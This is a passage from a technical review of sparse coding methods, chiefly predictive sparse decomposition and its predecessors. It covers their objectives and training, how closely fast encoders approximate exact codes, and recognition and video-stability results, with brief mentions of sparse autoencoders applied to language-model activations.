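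All the SESM codes in the comparison came from a single pass through the encoder, so the scores include any loss from skipping the search. That loss can't be measured without scores for the searched codes.

### Ten units that resembled ten digits

Ranzato and colleagues then trained a second SESM, with only 10 units, on 20,000 codes from the first. They raised αₛ from 0.2 to 1 so that ideally one unit would be active for each digit. To see what a unit represented, they switched on only that unit and passed the result through both decoders. The resulting images looked like prototypes of the digit classes, although training had used no labels.

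The method had exactly ten units, so the number of classes had to be known in advance. From some random starting points, it learned two shapes of 9 and no unit for 4. A code with one active unit out of ten is essentially a clustering, and the paper doesn't report how often the active unit matched a digit's true class. The images do show that the first layer's strokes combine into recognizable whole digits. A deep belief network, which is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, did not produce such prototypes because it spread its code over many units.

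### What the shared weights give up

Like the one-pass encoder in the two-atom example, a tied encoder cannot explain away, because it only computes the input's similarity to each atom and adds a bias. Ranzato gives the condition for the exact code in his thesis. For atoms of length one, each weight equals the result of subtracting the contributions of all the other atoms from x, taking the inner product of the remainder with the weight's own atom, and applying shrinkage.

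In the two-atom example, where the input equals the first atom, the inner products were 1 and 0.8. A steep logistic with a threshold of 0.9 would switch on only the correct unit, and the same threshold works for an input equal to the second atom. But if the first input is twice as bright, the inner products are 2 and 1.6, and both units switch on. Thresholds may therefore be enough for MNIST, where most strokes are about equally dark, but work less well for photographs with varying contrast.

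The dictionary can also change to suit the encoder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse tied encoders with atoms of length one and no biases. Let D_S contain the atoms active for an input, and let z_S be their weights. The encoder computes z_S = D_Sᵀx, while the weights with the least reconstruction error satisfy D_Sᵀx = D_SᵀD_S z_S. Both equations hold only if

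(D_SᵀD_S − I) z_S = 0

If the codes that use these atoms vary in enough directions, the atoms must be at right angles. Training thus tends to remove overlap between atoms that are active together, even if overlapping atoms would describe the data better. Atoms that are never active together can still overlap. Costa and Tolooshams found this pattern in experiments with constrained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Biases, free filter lengths or separate encoder directions let more of the overlap remain. SESM has biases and free lengths, so this tendency should be weaker in it than in the strictest case.

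A separate encoder can turn its filters away from competing atoms. In the two-atom example, the filters that recover the weights exactly have a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with their own atoms. The filters in the 2006 model stayed close to their atoms, but those in more recent sparse autoencoders differ more. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57, with lower values for features that resemble others, as we would expect if the filters correct for overlap. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports layer averages of about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, for the Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B. These results show that the filters differ from their atoms, but not how much the difference improves the codes.

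Ranzato tested tied and untied weights in his thesis, using autoencoders that had a thresholding nonlinearity and no search during training. The tied version reconstructed natural patches better, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.1 decibels against 14.3, and its filters gave 46% accuracy against 43% on Caltech 101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. But its codes were less sparse, with an average sum of absolute values of 5.1 against 3.1. He had set the sparsity level lower for the tied version, at 0.2 against 0.6, and the weaker penalty alone could explain the better reconstruction.

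## Predictive sparse decomposition: objective and training

In 2008, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun dropped the symmetric machine's shared matrix and nearly binary codes. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition (PSD), starts from the ordinary sparse coding objective, with a linear decoder and a penalty on the code's absolute values, and adds a penalty on the distance between the code and the output of a separate encoder. Kavukcuoglu (2011), in *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition*, explains the gain in terms of filters. Ordinary sparse coding learns only "reverse" filters, the atoms that turn a code into a patch, while PSD also learns "direct" filters, which turn a patch into a code.

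### The objective and the encoder

For each input, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues minimize

‖Y − BZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ + α‖Z − F(Y)‖²

where the encoder is

F(Y) = G tanh(WY + D)

Their notation differs from that of the earlier formulas. In particular, B is the dictionary and D is a vector of encoder biases. The sizes below are for their experiments with 9×9 patches and 64 atoms.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
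| Y | input patch | 81 values |
| B | dictionary, with one atom per column | 81×64 |
| Z | code | 64 values |
| W | encoder filters, one per row | 64×81 |
| D | encoder biases | 64 values |
| G | diagonal matrix of gains | 64 nonzero values |
| λ | weight of the sparsity penalty | one number |
| α | weight of the prediction term | one number |

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty of ordinary sparse coding, and the third is the prediction term. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016) writes the encoder one unit at a time. Unit k takes the inner product of the patch with its filter and adds its bias. It then applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies by its gain. G is diagonal, so each gain affects only one unit, and no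 unit's output depends on another's. The encoder therefore cannot use the activity of one atom to suppress another.

The encoder needs gains because the atoms are constrained to length one, which leaves the weights to account for the size of the input. A 9×9 patch with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one has length 9, so if it pointed in the same direction as an atom, that atom would need a weight of nearly 9. Without a gain, the encoder could never output more than 1.

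The biases matter less, and Kavukcuoglu leaves them out in his thesis. Changing the sign of every pixel in a patch changes the sign of every weight in its exact code, and the same is true of the code predicted by an encoder without biases.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues argue that the encoder must be nonlinear because the filters of an overcomplete code cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a linear encoder could not produce sparse codes. This is a good reason to reject a linear encoder but a weak reason to choose the hyperbolic tangent, which is almost linear near zero and flattens only large values, making outputs near zero hard to produce.

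The published objectives also differ in where they include a factor of ½. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues put ½ in front of the reconstruction error in plain sparse coding, but not in the PSD objective. They state that PSD reduces to plain sparse coding when α is 0, but this holds only if λ is doubled, since 0.2 without the ½ has the same effect as 0.1 with it. In his thesis, Kavukcuoglu puts the ½ back on the reconstruction error but leaves the prediction term without one, so the same α gives prediction twice as much weight relative to reconstruction as before. Both texts report α = 1 throughout, so it is unclear which balance the experiments used.

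### Training on one sample at a time

PSD training handles one input at a time and follows the same steps as the 2006 model, with one addition. As LeCun lists the steps, the program starts the search at the encoder's output, F(Y), and finds the Z that minimizes the full objective. It then changes B slightly to reduce the reconstruction error, and G, W and D to reduce the prediction error. Finally, it rescales the atoms to length one before taking the next input, which the 2006 program did not do. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used gradient descent for the search but note that any other optimization method would work.

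As in the 2006 model, the residual Y − BZ and the encoder's output both act on each weight during the search. The sparsity penalty also moves each weight towards zero at a constant rate. A weight can rest at exactly zero only if

|bₖᵀ(Y − BZ) + αF(Y)ₖ| ≤ λ/2

where bₖ is atom k. If the residual has nothing in common with the atom, then with λ = 0.2 and α = 1 the minimizing weight is zero whenever the encoder's output is between −0.1 and 0.1. The search can thus remove small false activations that the encoder produces. (Plain gradient descent only brings such a weight close to zero, whereas a method with a shrinkage function sets it to zero exactly.)

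The update to the dictionary B has the usual direction, (Y − BZ)Zᵀ. The prediction term doesn't contain B, so it affects the dictionary only by changing the codes. In the encoder, the error of unit k is Zₖ − F(Y)ₖ. The unit's gain changes in proportion to this error times the value of the hyperbolic tangent. Its bias changes in proportion to the error times the gain times the slope of the hyperbolic tangent, and its filter changes in proportion to that same product times the patch. When a unit is on the flat part of the curve, the slope is near zero, so the unit learns mainly through its gain.

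The dictionary and encoder updates can treat the code Z as a constant, even though the optimal Z depends on the parameters being updated. Z already minimizes the objective, so a small change in Z has almost no effect on the objective's value. The resulting gradients are exact only if the search for Z has converged.

How long does the search take? According to *Autoencoders*, gradient descent can find reasonable codes in as few as ten steps, because it starts from a good guess and the prediction term keeps the code near that guess anyway. The second reason can be made more precise. The reconstruction and prediction terms can be combined into one squared error:

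‖Y − BZ‖² + α‖F(Y) − Z‖² = ‖Y′ − B′Z‖²

Here Y′ is the patch with √α F(Y) appended to it, and B′ is the dictionary with √α times the identity matrix appended below it. PSD's search is therefore ordinary sparse coding of a longer input, using a dictionary with longer columns. When the original dictionary is overcomplete, some changes to the code don't change the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error alone can't determine the code. With the identity rows appended, every change to the code changes the reconstruction, so there is exactly one best code.

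This also guarantees that one pass of ISTA on the PSD objective multiplies the distance from the best code by at most L/(L + α), where L is the largest eigenvalue of BᵀB. With α = 1, ten passes leave less than 2% of the initial distance if L = 2, but could leave as much as 39% if L = 10. The quality of the encoder's first guess therefore matters more when L is large.

PSD learned 256 atoms from 12×12 patches of the Berkeley photographs. These atoms were localized edge detectors at various scales, positions and orientations. PSD learned pen strokes when trained on handwritten digits. Kavukcuoglu reports that the images needed no preprocessing in either case.

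### Two ways to compute a code after training

One way to use the trained model is to find a code for each new input by minimizing the full objective. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues call this optimal inference. It isn't exact inference for sparse coding, because the objective still contains the prediction term. Each iteration needs two matrix-vector products, one to compute the objective's value and one to compute its derivatives.

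The other way is to use the encoder's output as the code, which takes one matrix-vector product. For 64 atoms and 9×9 patches, this requires 5,184 multiplications plus a few operations per unit, compared with 10,368 multiplications for each iteration of the search. Kavukcuoglu says in his thesis that the group used only the encoder for recognition.

For a given dictionary, every input has three codes: (1) the exact code, which minimizes the objective without the prediction term, (2) the code that minimizes the full PSD objective, and (3) the encoder's output. The second is a compromise between the other two, so a bad prediction affects it as well. Gregor and LeCun write in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network with Local Receptive Fields* (2010) that the prediction will be quite close to the optimal code for inputs near the bulk of the training data. Training does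 not ensure that the encoder is accurate away from those inputs. Exact inference avoids this problem because it does not depend on the encoder, although the dictionary may still suit unusual inputs badly.

### From sparse coding to a sparse autoencoder

The value of α determines how closely the code follows the encoder. Take a dictionary with a single atom equal to 1, an input of 1, λ = 0.2 and an encoder that currently outputs 0.5. The objective is

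(1 − z)² + 0.2|z| + α(z − 0.5)²

Setting its derivative to zero for positive z gives

z = (0.9 + 0.5α)/(1 + α)

This is a weighted average of 0.9, the best code without the prediction term, and 0.5, the encoder's output. The weights are 1 and α, respectively. The last column of the table gives the sum of the first two terms, (1 − z)² + 0.2|z|.

| α | Code | Reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty |
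|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| towards infinity | 0.5 | 0.35 |

At α = 1, the code moves halfway to the encoder's output, but the value in the last column rises by only a quarter of the full difference because the increase is proportional to the square of the code's distance from 0.9.

When α is 0, the encoder has no influence on the codes or the dictionary. Training is then ordinary sparse coding, as in Olshausen and Field, and the encoder is trained separately to predict the resulting codes. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried this and found similar recognition accuracy, but the encoder's codes were usually less sparse and training took considerably longer overall.

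When α is positive and finite, the search pulls the codes towards what the encoder can currently produce, as in the 2006 and 2007 models. The group's PSD experiments all use α = 1, a natural choice when atoms have length one. Changing a single weight then changes the reconstruction by the same distance, so α = 1 penalizes reconstruction and prediction errors equally. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report no other finite value, so the results don't show how sensitive PSD is to the choice.

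As α goes to infinity, the code has to equal the encoder's output. In his thesis, Kavukcuoglu writes out what is left, which in the notation of the 2008 paper, without the ½, is

‖Y − BF(Y)‖² + λ‖F(Y)‖₁

This is the objective of a sparse autoencoder. *Representation Learning* also describes PSD as an autoencoder whose codes have some freedom to improve the reconstruction.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also trained the system as an autoencoder, in experiments they mention but did not publish. They found it very fast, and it could produce good codes when there were about as many atoms as input dimensions. For highly overcomplete codes, training with the search and a finite α gave better features. Ranzato also concluded in his thesis that the search is crucial for such codes, but he co-authored the 2008 paper, so the two statements may rest partly on the same experiments. A plausible explanation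 is that atoms overlap more as their number grows, so an encoder whose units do not interact makes more errors that a search would correct. If the dictionary learns from the encoder's output alone, it learns from those errors too.

### What the encoder ends up learning

The one-atom example fixed the encoder's output at 0.5, but during training the output would move towards the code. Once it reached 0.7, the next search at α = 1 would give a code of 0.8, and once it reached 0.8, the next would give 0.85. The output and the code both approach 0.9, the exact code.

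The same is true in general for a fixed dictionary. If an encoder perfectly predicts the code that the search finds, the prediction term is zero and doesn't shift the code, so that code must be the exact one. A sufficiently flexible encoder would therefore learn exact codes at any positive α. The prediction term has a lasting effect only on inputs where the encoder can't reproduce the exact code.

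Overlapping atoms are the main cause of such failures, and the prediction term has the most influence when atoms overlap, as the earlier two-atom example shows. The atoms were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input was (1, 0). The exact code was (0.9, 0), while a one-pass encoder gave (0.9, 0.7). With λ = 0.2 and α = 1, the PSD search gives about (0.74, 0.40). This λ matches the earlier penalty of 0.1 because the objective no longer includes the factor of ½.

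The search corrects the total of the two weights more than it corrects how the weight is split between the atoms. The total is 1.6 in the encoder's code and 0.9 in the exact code, and the search brings it to 1.14, about two-thirds of the way. The difference between the weights is 0.2 in the encoder's code and 0.9 in the exact code, and the search raises it only to 0.33. This happens because changing the total alters the reconstruction a great deal, while shifting weight from one atom to the other alters it little. For such a shift, the prediction term outweighs the reconstruction error five to one. Explaining away requires this kind of shift, so at α = 1 the search does only part of it unless the encoder improves.

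The choice of α also affects which errors the encoder learns to avoid. Suppose the dictionary is fixed and each weight keeps its sign. Minimizing over the code then leaves a penalty on the encoder's distance from the exact code, and the penalty depends on the direction of the error. For an eigenvector of BᵀB with eigenvalue μ, a squared error in that direction has weight

αμ/(α + μ)

In the two-atom example, μ is 1.8 for an error in the total and 0.2 for an error in the division.

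- If α is very small, the weights are almost equal. The encoder learns to minimize the plain distance from the exact code, as an encoder fitted afterwards does.
- At α = 1, an error in the total counts about four times as much as an error of the same size in the division.
- As α goes to infinity, the ratio rises to nine. The encoder now minimizes the excess in the sparse coding objective and pays little attention to errors that hardly change the reconstruction.

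The amortization gap can be measured as a distance between codes or as a difference in the objective, and α shifts training from minimizing the first towards minimizing the second. An encoder with limited capacity cannot minimize both at once. This calculation explains only part of the difference between the three cases, because it leaves out weights that switch on or off and changes to the dictionary during training.

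### An approximation or a regularizer

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent describe the prediction term as a way to train a fast approximation to sparse coding. They also describe it as a regularizer, an added penalty that here favours sparse codes that a smooth and efficient encoder can nearly compute.

PSD's inventors used both descriptions. In his thesis, Kavukcuoglu introduces the encoder as a way to reduce the computation needed for inference. Ranzato's thesis treats predictability as a goal in itself, saying that codes should be sparse, reconstruct the input and be "directly predictable by some learned mapping". In the 2008 paper, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun write that if plain sparse coding has several solutions, the prediction term will favour dictionaries and codes that are easy to predict. At α = 1, the term does more than choose among those solutions,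 because the objective also allows a worse reconstruction or a less sparse code in return for a better prediction.

The later paper *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* keeps the prediction term in the objective that FISTA minimizes, to encourage codes that the encoder can learn. The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* describes joint training as a way to regularize the decoder, and also interprets PSD probabilistically, as maximizing a lower bound on the probability of the data. *Representation Learning* explains this as a form of variational learning, which fits a model together with a simplified guess about its hidden variables. In PSD, the guess is a single code for each input. Training improves the model by reducing the reconstruction error, and improves the guess by bringing the encoder's output and the code closer together.

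Smoothness is the main reason to want a regularizer. Bengio and his co-authors describe exact sparse codes as highly non-smooth or even non-differentiable, which makes it hard to train a sparse coding stage together with later stages of a network. Suppose two active atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and the input moves by 0.01 along the difference between them. The exact weights then move by about 0.07 each, in opposite directions. In the PSD search with α = 1 and the encoder's output held fixed, they move by 0.0007. If the encoder's output also changes, 99% of its change in this direction passes to the code. PSD codes are therefore about as smooth as the encoder where atoms nearly coincide, and the encoder is smooth as long as its gains and filters are not too large.

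If the encoder serves only to approximate the exact sparse codes, the exact codes should work at least as well in recognition but take longer to compute. A more accurate encoder should then be better, and fitting it after the dictionary should do no harm, because its targets are the exact codes. If the prediction term is useful as a regularizer, the encoder's codes could work better than exact ones, and making them more accurate could even reduce recognition accuracy. Joint training should also produce a dictionary whose codes are easier to predict.

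Separately fitted encoders gave similar accuracy, which suggests that recognition did not depend on adapting the dictionary to the encoder. This result is little evidence of whether smooth codes help, since an encoder fitted afterwards has the same form and can be just as smooth. Comparing the encoder's output with the codes found by minimizing the full objective would show whether the search still helps once the prediction term has smoothed its result, but the group used only the encoder for recognition.

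## How close the 2008 encoder came to exact codes

To find out how accurate PSD's encoder was, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues compared it directly with an exact method. They took 20,000 test patches of 9×9 pixels from the Berkeley photographs, gave each patch a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and computed its code of 64 weights in four ways:

- feature-sign search on the ordinary sparse coding objective, which gives the exact code
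- gradient descent on the full PSD objective, including the prediction term
- the PSD encoder, trained together with the dictionary
- a second encoder, trained separately to reproduce the exact codes.

### The size of the error

They measured agreement between two sets of codes as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

10 log₁₀(variance of the target codes / variance of the error)

The last column of the table expresses each ratio as the share of the target's variance that the approximation leaves unexplained. At 10 decibels, that share is a tenth. An encoder that always returned zero would score about 0 decibels.

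| Target | Approximation | Ratio (decibels) | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the PSD objective | PSD encoder | 8.6 | 14% |
| Exact code | Minimum of the PSD objective | 5.2 | 30% |
| Exact code | PSD encoder | 3.1 | 49% |
| Exact code | Separately trained encoder | 3.2 | 48% |

The PSD encoder therefore missed about half the variance of the exact codes. Its typical error was 70% as large as the typical code.

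The first two rows split this loss into two steps. Going from the exact code to the minimum of the PSD objective loses 30%, and going from there to the encoder's output loses another 14%. (The steps need not add up to 49%, because the errors can be correlated and the 14% is measured against the variance of a different set of codes.) Most of the loss seems to come from changing the objective, but this change does harm mainly because the encoder is inaccurate. If the encoder were perfect, the change would leave the exact code unaltered. The 14% also understates the encoder's error, because the prediction term has already pulled the target towards the encoder's output.

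If the two sets of codes have similar variance, the PSD minimum was closer to the encoder's output than to the exact code. We would expect this if most of the encoder's errors are in how it divides weight between overlapping atoms, because the search at α = 1 corrects such errors only weakly. Another possible cause is the missing factor of ½ in the PSD objective. If the group used the same λ for both objectives exactly as printed, the PSD search had half the effective sparsity penalty, and some of the 30% is unrelated to prediction.

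### The encoder's form or its training

In the last two rows, the encoder trained separately to predict the exact codes scored only 0.1 decibels higher than the PSD encoder, so joint training did almost no harm by this measure. The error more likely comes from the design both encoders share, in which units can't respond to one another. Gregor and LeCun's later results support this explanation, since they got much smaller prediction errors with encoders that include inhibition between units, although both of the earlier encoders may also have been badly trained.

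This reasoning is most straightforward if all four methods used the same dictionary. The 2008 paper says only that the algorithms "were trained to learn sparse codes with 64 units", and Kavukcuoglu repeats the table in his thesis without identifying the dictionary used for feature-sign search. If feature-sign search and PSD had learned separate dictionaries, weights in the same position in the two codes would belong to different atoms. Two unrelated codes of equal variance would give a ratio of about −3 decibels, far below the 5.2 and 3.1 in the table. The first three rows must therefore use the same dictionary or closely matching ones.

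The meaning of the fourth row is less certain, because an encoder could score 3.2 on exact codes from any dictionary. If the dictionary came from PSD, its atoms had already adapted to make the codes predictable, which would have helped both encoders. If it came from ordinary sparse coding, the result suggests that adapting the atoms did little to make the codes more predictable. The table doesn't show in either case that joint training made the encoder less accurate.

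### What kind of error it was

A signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show whether the encoder's codes were too dense, too small or active in the wrong places. Ranzato gives some indication of this in an appendix to his thesis. He trained PSD with 405 atoms on 9×9 patches and compared the encoder's output with the codes that minimize the PSD objective.

| Code | Reconstruction (decibels) | Average sum of absolute weights |
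|---|---|---|
| PSD encoder | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Minimum of the PSD objective | 14.6 | 2.8 |

The encoder's codes reconstructed the patches slightly better than the exact codes, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 3.5%, but their weights added up to twice as much. With the sparsity penalty set to 0.6, the larger sum adds about 1.7 to the objective. In this experiment the encoder lost sparsity but not reconstruction accuracy, as we would expect from a one-pass encoder, which cannot explain away.

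### Speed

The PSD encoder computed codes more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, which Kavukcuoglu and colleagues considered the fastest exact method. At the sparsity setting that gave the best recognition accuracy, it was more than 800 times faster.

The ratio varies because the encoder always does the same amount of work, but feature-sign search takes longer when more weights are active. The 800-fold figure therefore suggests that recognition worked best with relatively dense codes.

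### Recognizing objects

The group tested the codes on Caltech 101, using 30 training images per object category. They computed 64 weights at each of 128×128 positions, took absolute values, averaged the maps down to 30×30, and passed them to a linear support vector machine classifier. The system reached 53% accuracy.

At the same λ, exact codes were generally sparser than the encoder's. The group therefore compared accuracy at equal sparsity, measured as the average sum of absolute weights, and reported that the encoder was more accurate than feature-sign search.

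They published the size of this advantage only as a plot. The version in Ranzato's thesis has four curves, for the two encoders, the exact codes and the minimum of the PSD objective. (The group usually used only the encoder for recognition.) Its vertical axis runs from 47% to 53% and covers every method and sparsity level, so the encoder's advantage at any one sparsity level must be smaller than six percentage points. Some of that advantage may be noise, since differences within 1% are not statistically significant, according to the caption.

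The group describes the encoder's recognition accuracy differently in different places. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, they claim "even better accuracy" than exact sparse coding, but in the summary they say that the encoder is fast "without compromising the recognition accuracy". In his thesis, Kavukcuoglu calls the result "slightly better". The claim in the summary is the safest, because recognition accuracy did not measurably drop even though the encoder missed half the variance of the exact codes.

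Two details of the experiment mean that the result could have other causes. The group describes the feature detectors as coming either from feature-sign search or from PSD, so the systems may have differed in their dictionaries as well as in how they computed codes. Kavukcuoglu's thesis also lists a contrast normalization step after the absolute values. The 2008 paper and Ranzato's thesis do not mention this step, although all three report 53%.

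### Worst reconstruction, best classification

On MNIST, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues compared PSD with PCA, a restricted Boltzmann machine and SESM. They trained each method on the first 20,000 digits, then trained a linear classifier on its codes using 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled digits per class. PSD had 256 units, and its codes came from the encoder.

PSD had the highest reconstruction error of the four methods and the best recognition accuracy on the test digits. This extends the finding from the SESM experiments that the method with the lowest reconstruction error need not classify best. The comparison did not include exact codes, so it is weaker evidence about how much is lost by predicting codes instead of computing them exactly. When Gregor and LeCun later compared predicted and exact codes on MNIST, the exact codes performed better.

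### Stability from one video frame to the next

LeCun explains the group's Caltech result in his slides, writing that predicted features give better recognition because they are more stable than those from a sparse search.

The group tested stability on "foreman", a standard video clip. They took 784 evenly spaced patches of 9×9 pixels from each of 400 frames, and computed 128 weights for each patch with both feature-sign search and the PSD encoder. Both methods used the dictionary PSD had learned from the Berkeley photographs. The group then recorded whether each weight was negative, zero or positive, and how often this changed between successive frames.

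The encoder's outputs are never exactly zero, so the group set small ones to zero. They chose the threshold to give both methods the same average number of zeros. About 4% of the weights, or roughly five out of 128, remained active.

| Change in a weight | Exact codes, successive frames | Encoder, successive frames | Encoder, random pairs of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive stays positive | 59% | 95% | 59% |
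| Negative stays negative | 60% | 94% | 54% |
| Positive becomes zero | 41% | 5% | 41% |
| Negative becomes zero | 40% | 6% | 45% |
| Zero stays zero | 99% | 100% | 98% |

About two in five active weights in the exact codes dropped to zero by the next frame, compared with about one in twenty for the encoder. Weights very rarely jumped directly between positive and negative in either code. By this measure, exact codes of neighbouring frames were about as different as the encoder's codes of frames picked at random.

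That comparison makes exact codes look worse than they are. With only 4% of weights active, a positive weight would rarely stay positive by chance if the two frames were unrelated and all units were equally active. The 59% for random pairs therefore means that parts of the picture hardly changed during the clip, or that a few units were active most of the time. The group did not publish a figure for exact codes on random pairs, so we can't tell how much exact codes gained from the similarity of successive frames.

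Counting signs also ignores the size of the weights. A weight that falls from 0.01 to zero counts as much as one that falls from 3 to zero, even though the first change would barely affect a classifier.

Kavukcuoglu later measured stability by the angle between the codes of successive frames, which takes size into account. On 60 frames of video, he found that exact codes became less stable as he lowered λ. A weaker penalty leaves more atoms active, and many combinations of atoms from an overcomplete dictionary then give nearly the same reconstruction error.

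The size of the effect depends on how much the active atoms overlap. As long as the same atoms stay active with the same signs, a small change in the input can change the exact code by up to 1/√μ times as much, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between those atoms. For the earlier pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the factor is 10. The PSD encoder has no such amplification built in. Its output can change by at most the size of the input change times the encoder's largest gain times the largest singular value of its filter matrix.

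Kavukcuoglu attributes the instability to choosing the single best code, and he tried to remove the instability without an encoder. His method fits a Gaussian distribution over possible codes and uses its mean as the code. In effect, this replaces the sharp corner of the absolute-value penalty at zero with a smooth curve, so small weights no longer have to jump to exactly zero. The resulting codes changed less between frames than ordinary sparse codes did. The method would have been a good way to test whether stability improves recognition, because it makes the codes more stable while still finding them by search, but he left that experiment for later work.

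### Why less accurate codes may classify as well

Smoothness may explain the encoder's recognition results. The video test shows that the encoder was more stable, but the group never tested how changing stability alone affected recognition. The encoder's codes also differed from exact codes in other ways, most obviously in being denser.

Matching the average sum of absolute weights does not remove this difference. The codes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) have the same sum, but the second has four active atoms. Since the encoder never outputs an exact zero, its codes can spread the same total over many more atoms.

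In his appendix, Ranzato compared the recognition accuracy of four encoders, including PSD's and the tied and untied autoencoders described earlier. Their ranking follows the total weight in their codes, which hints that density matters.

| Encoder | Average sum of absolute weights | Accuracy on Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|
| PSD | 5.6 | 47% |
| Thresholding encoder with tied weights | 5.1 | 46% |
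| PSD without the search during training | 3.4 | 45% |
| Thresholding encoder with separate weights | 3.1 | 43% |

There are only four systems, the differences between neighbouring rows are small, and Ranzato measured the two columns with different filters. Still, all four systems compute codes in one pass, so the ranking is not a comparison between an encoder and a search.

Independent experiments gave a similar result. In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011) learned filters with a sparsity penalty, then computed features from them either by sparse optimization or by plain convolution, which takes the inner product of each filter with every patch. Convolution did at least as well as sparse optimization on CIFAR-10 and Caltech 101. On CIFAR-10 images with very slight noise, convolution reached 69.4% accuracy, while sparse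 optimization reached 68.7% with 83% of the weights active, 64.5% with 43% active and 54.4% with 11% active.

Plain convolution is both smooth and dense, so its success alone doesn't show which property matters. The decline in recognition with increasing sparsity favours density over smoothness as the explanation. In Kavukcuoglu's video test, a stronger sparsity penalty made exact codes more stable, so it should have helped recognition if instability were the main problem. This evidence is only indirect, because the two groups used different images and dictionaries.

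Density can't be the whole explanation either. Rigamonti and colleagues also tried matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time. Its features gave much less accurate classification than those from gradient descent, even though both used the same number of active weights and had a similar reconstruction error. The researchers suggest that matching pursuit concentrates on details peculiar to each image, which makes images of the same class look less alike.

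A third explanation is that two quite different sets of codes can give the classifier similar inputs, because the codes are processed before they reach it. Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights, and averaging over neighbouring positions, known as pooling, discards their exact locations and most of the zeros. Rigamonti and colleagues found that features were dense after pooling, however sparse they had been before it. If an exact code switches between two similar atoms from one position to the next, pooling also smooths out much of the switching.

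These later steps affected accuracy far more than the choice between exact and predicted codes. When Ranzato removed the absolute values from the PSD system, test accuracy fell from 53% to 16%, though the classifier still got every training image right. LeCun's slides report a similar drop, from 50.0% to 14.5%, for a version without contrast normalization. Ranzato gives two likely reasons. An edge marks an object's outline whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, so the sign is a distraction. Also, the filters respond with alternating signs around an edge, so averaging the signed responses would largely cancel them.

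Pooling explains well why an inaccurate encoder might do no harm, but not why it would do better than exact codes. The reported advantage is so small that there may be little to explain. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) shows that even simpler soft-threshold features, which performed very well on several image benchmarks, are an approximate solution to sparse coding with non-negative weights. Each feature is the inner product of a patch with an atom, minus a threshold, with negative results set to zero. This amounts to the first pass of ISTA for that problem.

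Exact codes sometimes do better in this comparison. They had an advantage with few labels in Coates and Ng's CIFAR-10 experiments, which fits poorly with the Caltech result at 30 images per class. Sparse optimization can also be worthwhile when images are noisy. When Rigamonti and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images, sparse optimization reached 63.5% accuracy, with 69% of its weights active, against 60.3% for convolution. But it did worse than convolution when they drew random lines across the images, because it used its weights to reconstruct the area around the lines.

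## Versions for shifted features and whole images, 2007 to 2010

PSD learns from isolated patches, but a recognition system applies its encoder at every position of an image, which makes the encoder's sensitivity to position a problem. Each atom matches an edge at one place and orientation, so if the edge shifts by a pixel or two, a different atom can represent it and the patch's code can change completely.

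Coding overlapping patches separately also repeats the same information. Two 9×9 patches that are one pixel apart share 72 of their 81 pixels, so the encoder codes those pixels twice. The dictionary has to reconstruct an edge anywhere in a patch, so it learns shifted copies of the same edge detector. Kavukcuoglu suggests in his thesis that this may be why recognition accuracy levelled off as the group added filters.

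### Storing positions separately

In 2007, a year before PSD, Ranzato, Huang and colleagues separated the features in a patch from their positions in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*. Their encoder slides each filter over the patch and keeps only the largest response. This maximum goes into the code, and its position goes directly to the decoder. The decoder places each matching atom at its position, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. If a feature moves within the patch, the position sent to the decoder changes but the code stays the same.

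The first test of the model used 17×17 images of two crossing bars, each with one of four orientations and one of 25 positions. With four 7×7 filters, the model learned one bar detector for each orientation, but an ordinary autoencoder with four hidden units learned none. On MNIST, with the sparsifying logistic from 2006, the model learned 50 parts of digits, none of which was a shifted copy of another.

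Training follows the 2006 procedure, except that the positions the encoder chooses stay fixed during the search. The search can therefore correct a feature's weight but not its position. The model also assumes that each feature occurs at most once in a patch.

For recognition, Ranzato and colleagues stacked two of these stages. They also replaced the logistic with a hyperbolic tangent that had a trainable gain and bias, because the nearly binary codes carried too little information for classification. PSD's encoder later had the same form. A small neural network used as the classifier had an error rate of 0.64% on MNIST, close to the 0.60% of the 2006 model. On Caltech 101, a support vector machine reached 54% accuracy with 30 training images per category.

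Ranzato and colleagues write that one pass through the encoder gives "a good approximation" of the code found by the search, but report no measurement. The recognition experiments don't test this claim, because the classifiers received the output of the new nonlinearity instead of the predicted sparse codes.

### Invariant PSD

The 2007 model tolerates shifts because it takes a maximum over positions. In 2009, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues aimed to learn tolerance of other changes too, such as small rotations, in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*. Their method, invariant PSD, fixes in advance which units to combine and then learns suitable atoms for them.

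The units lie on a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Overlapping square windows of the grid form groups called pools, and each pool i has a pooled value

vᵢ = √(Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ²)

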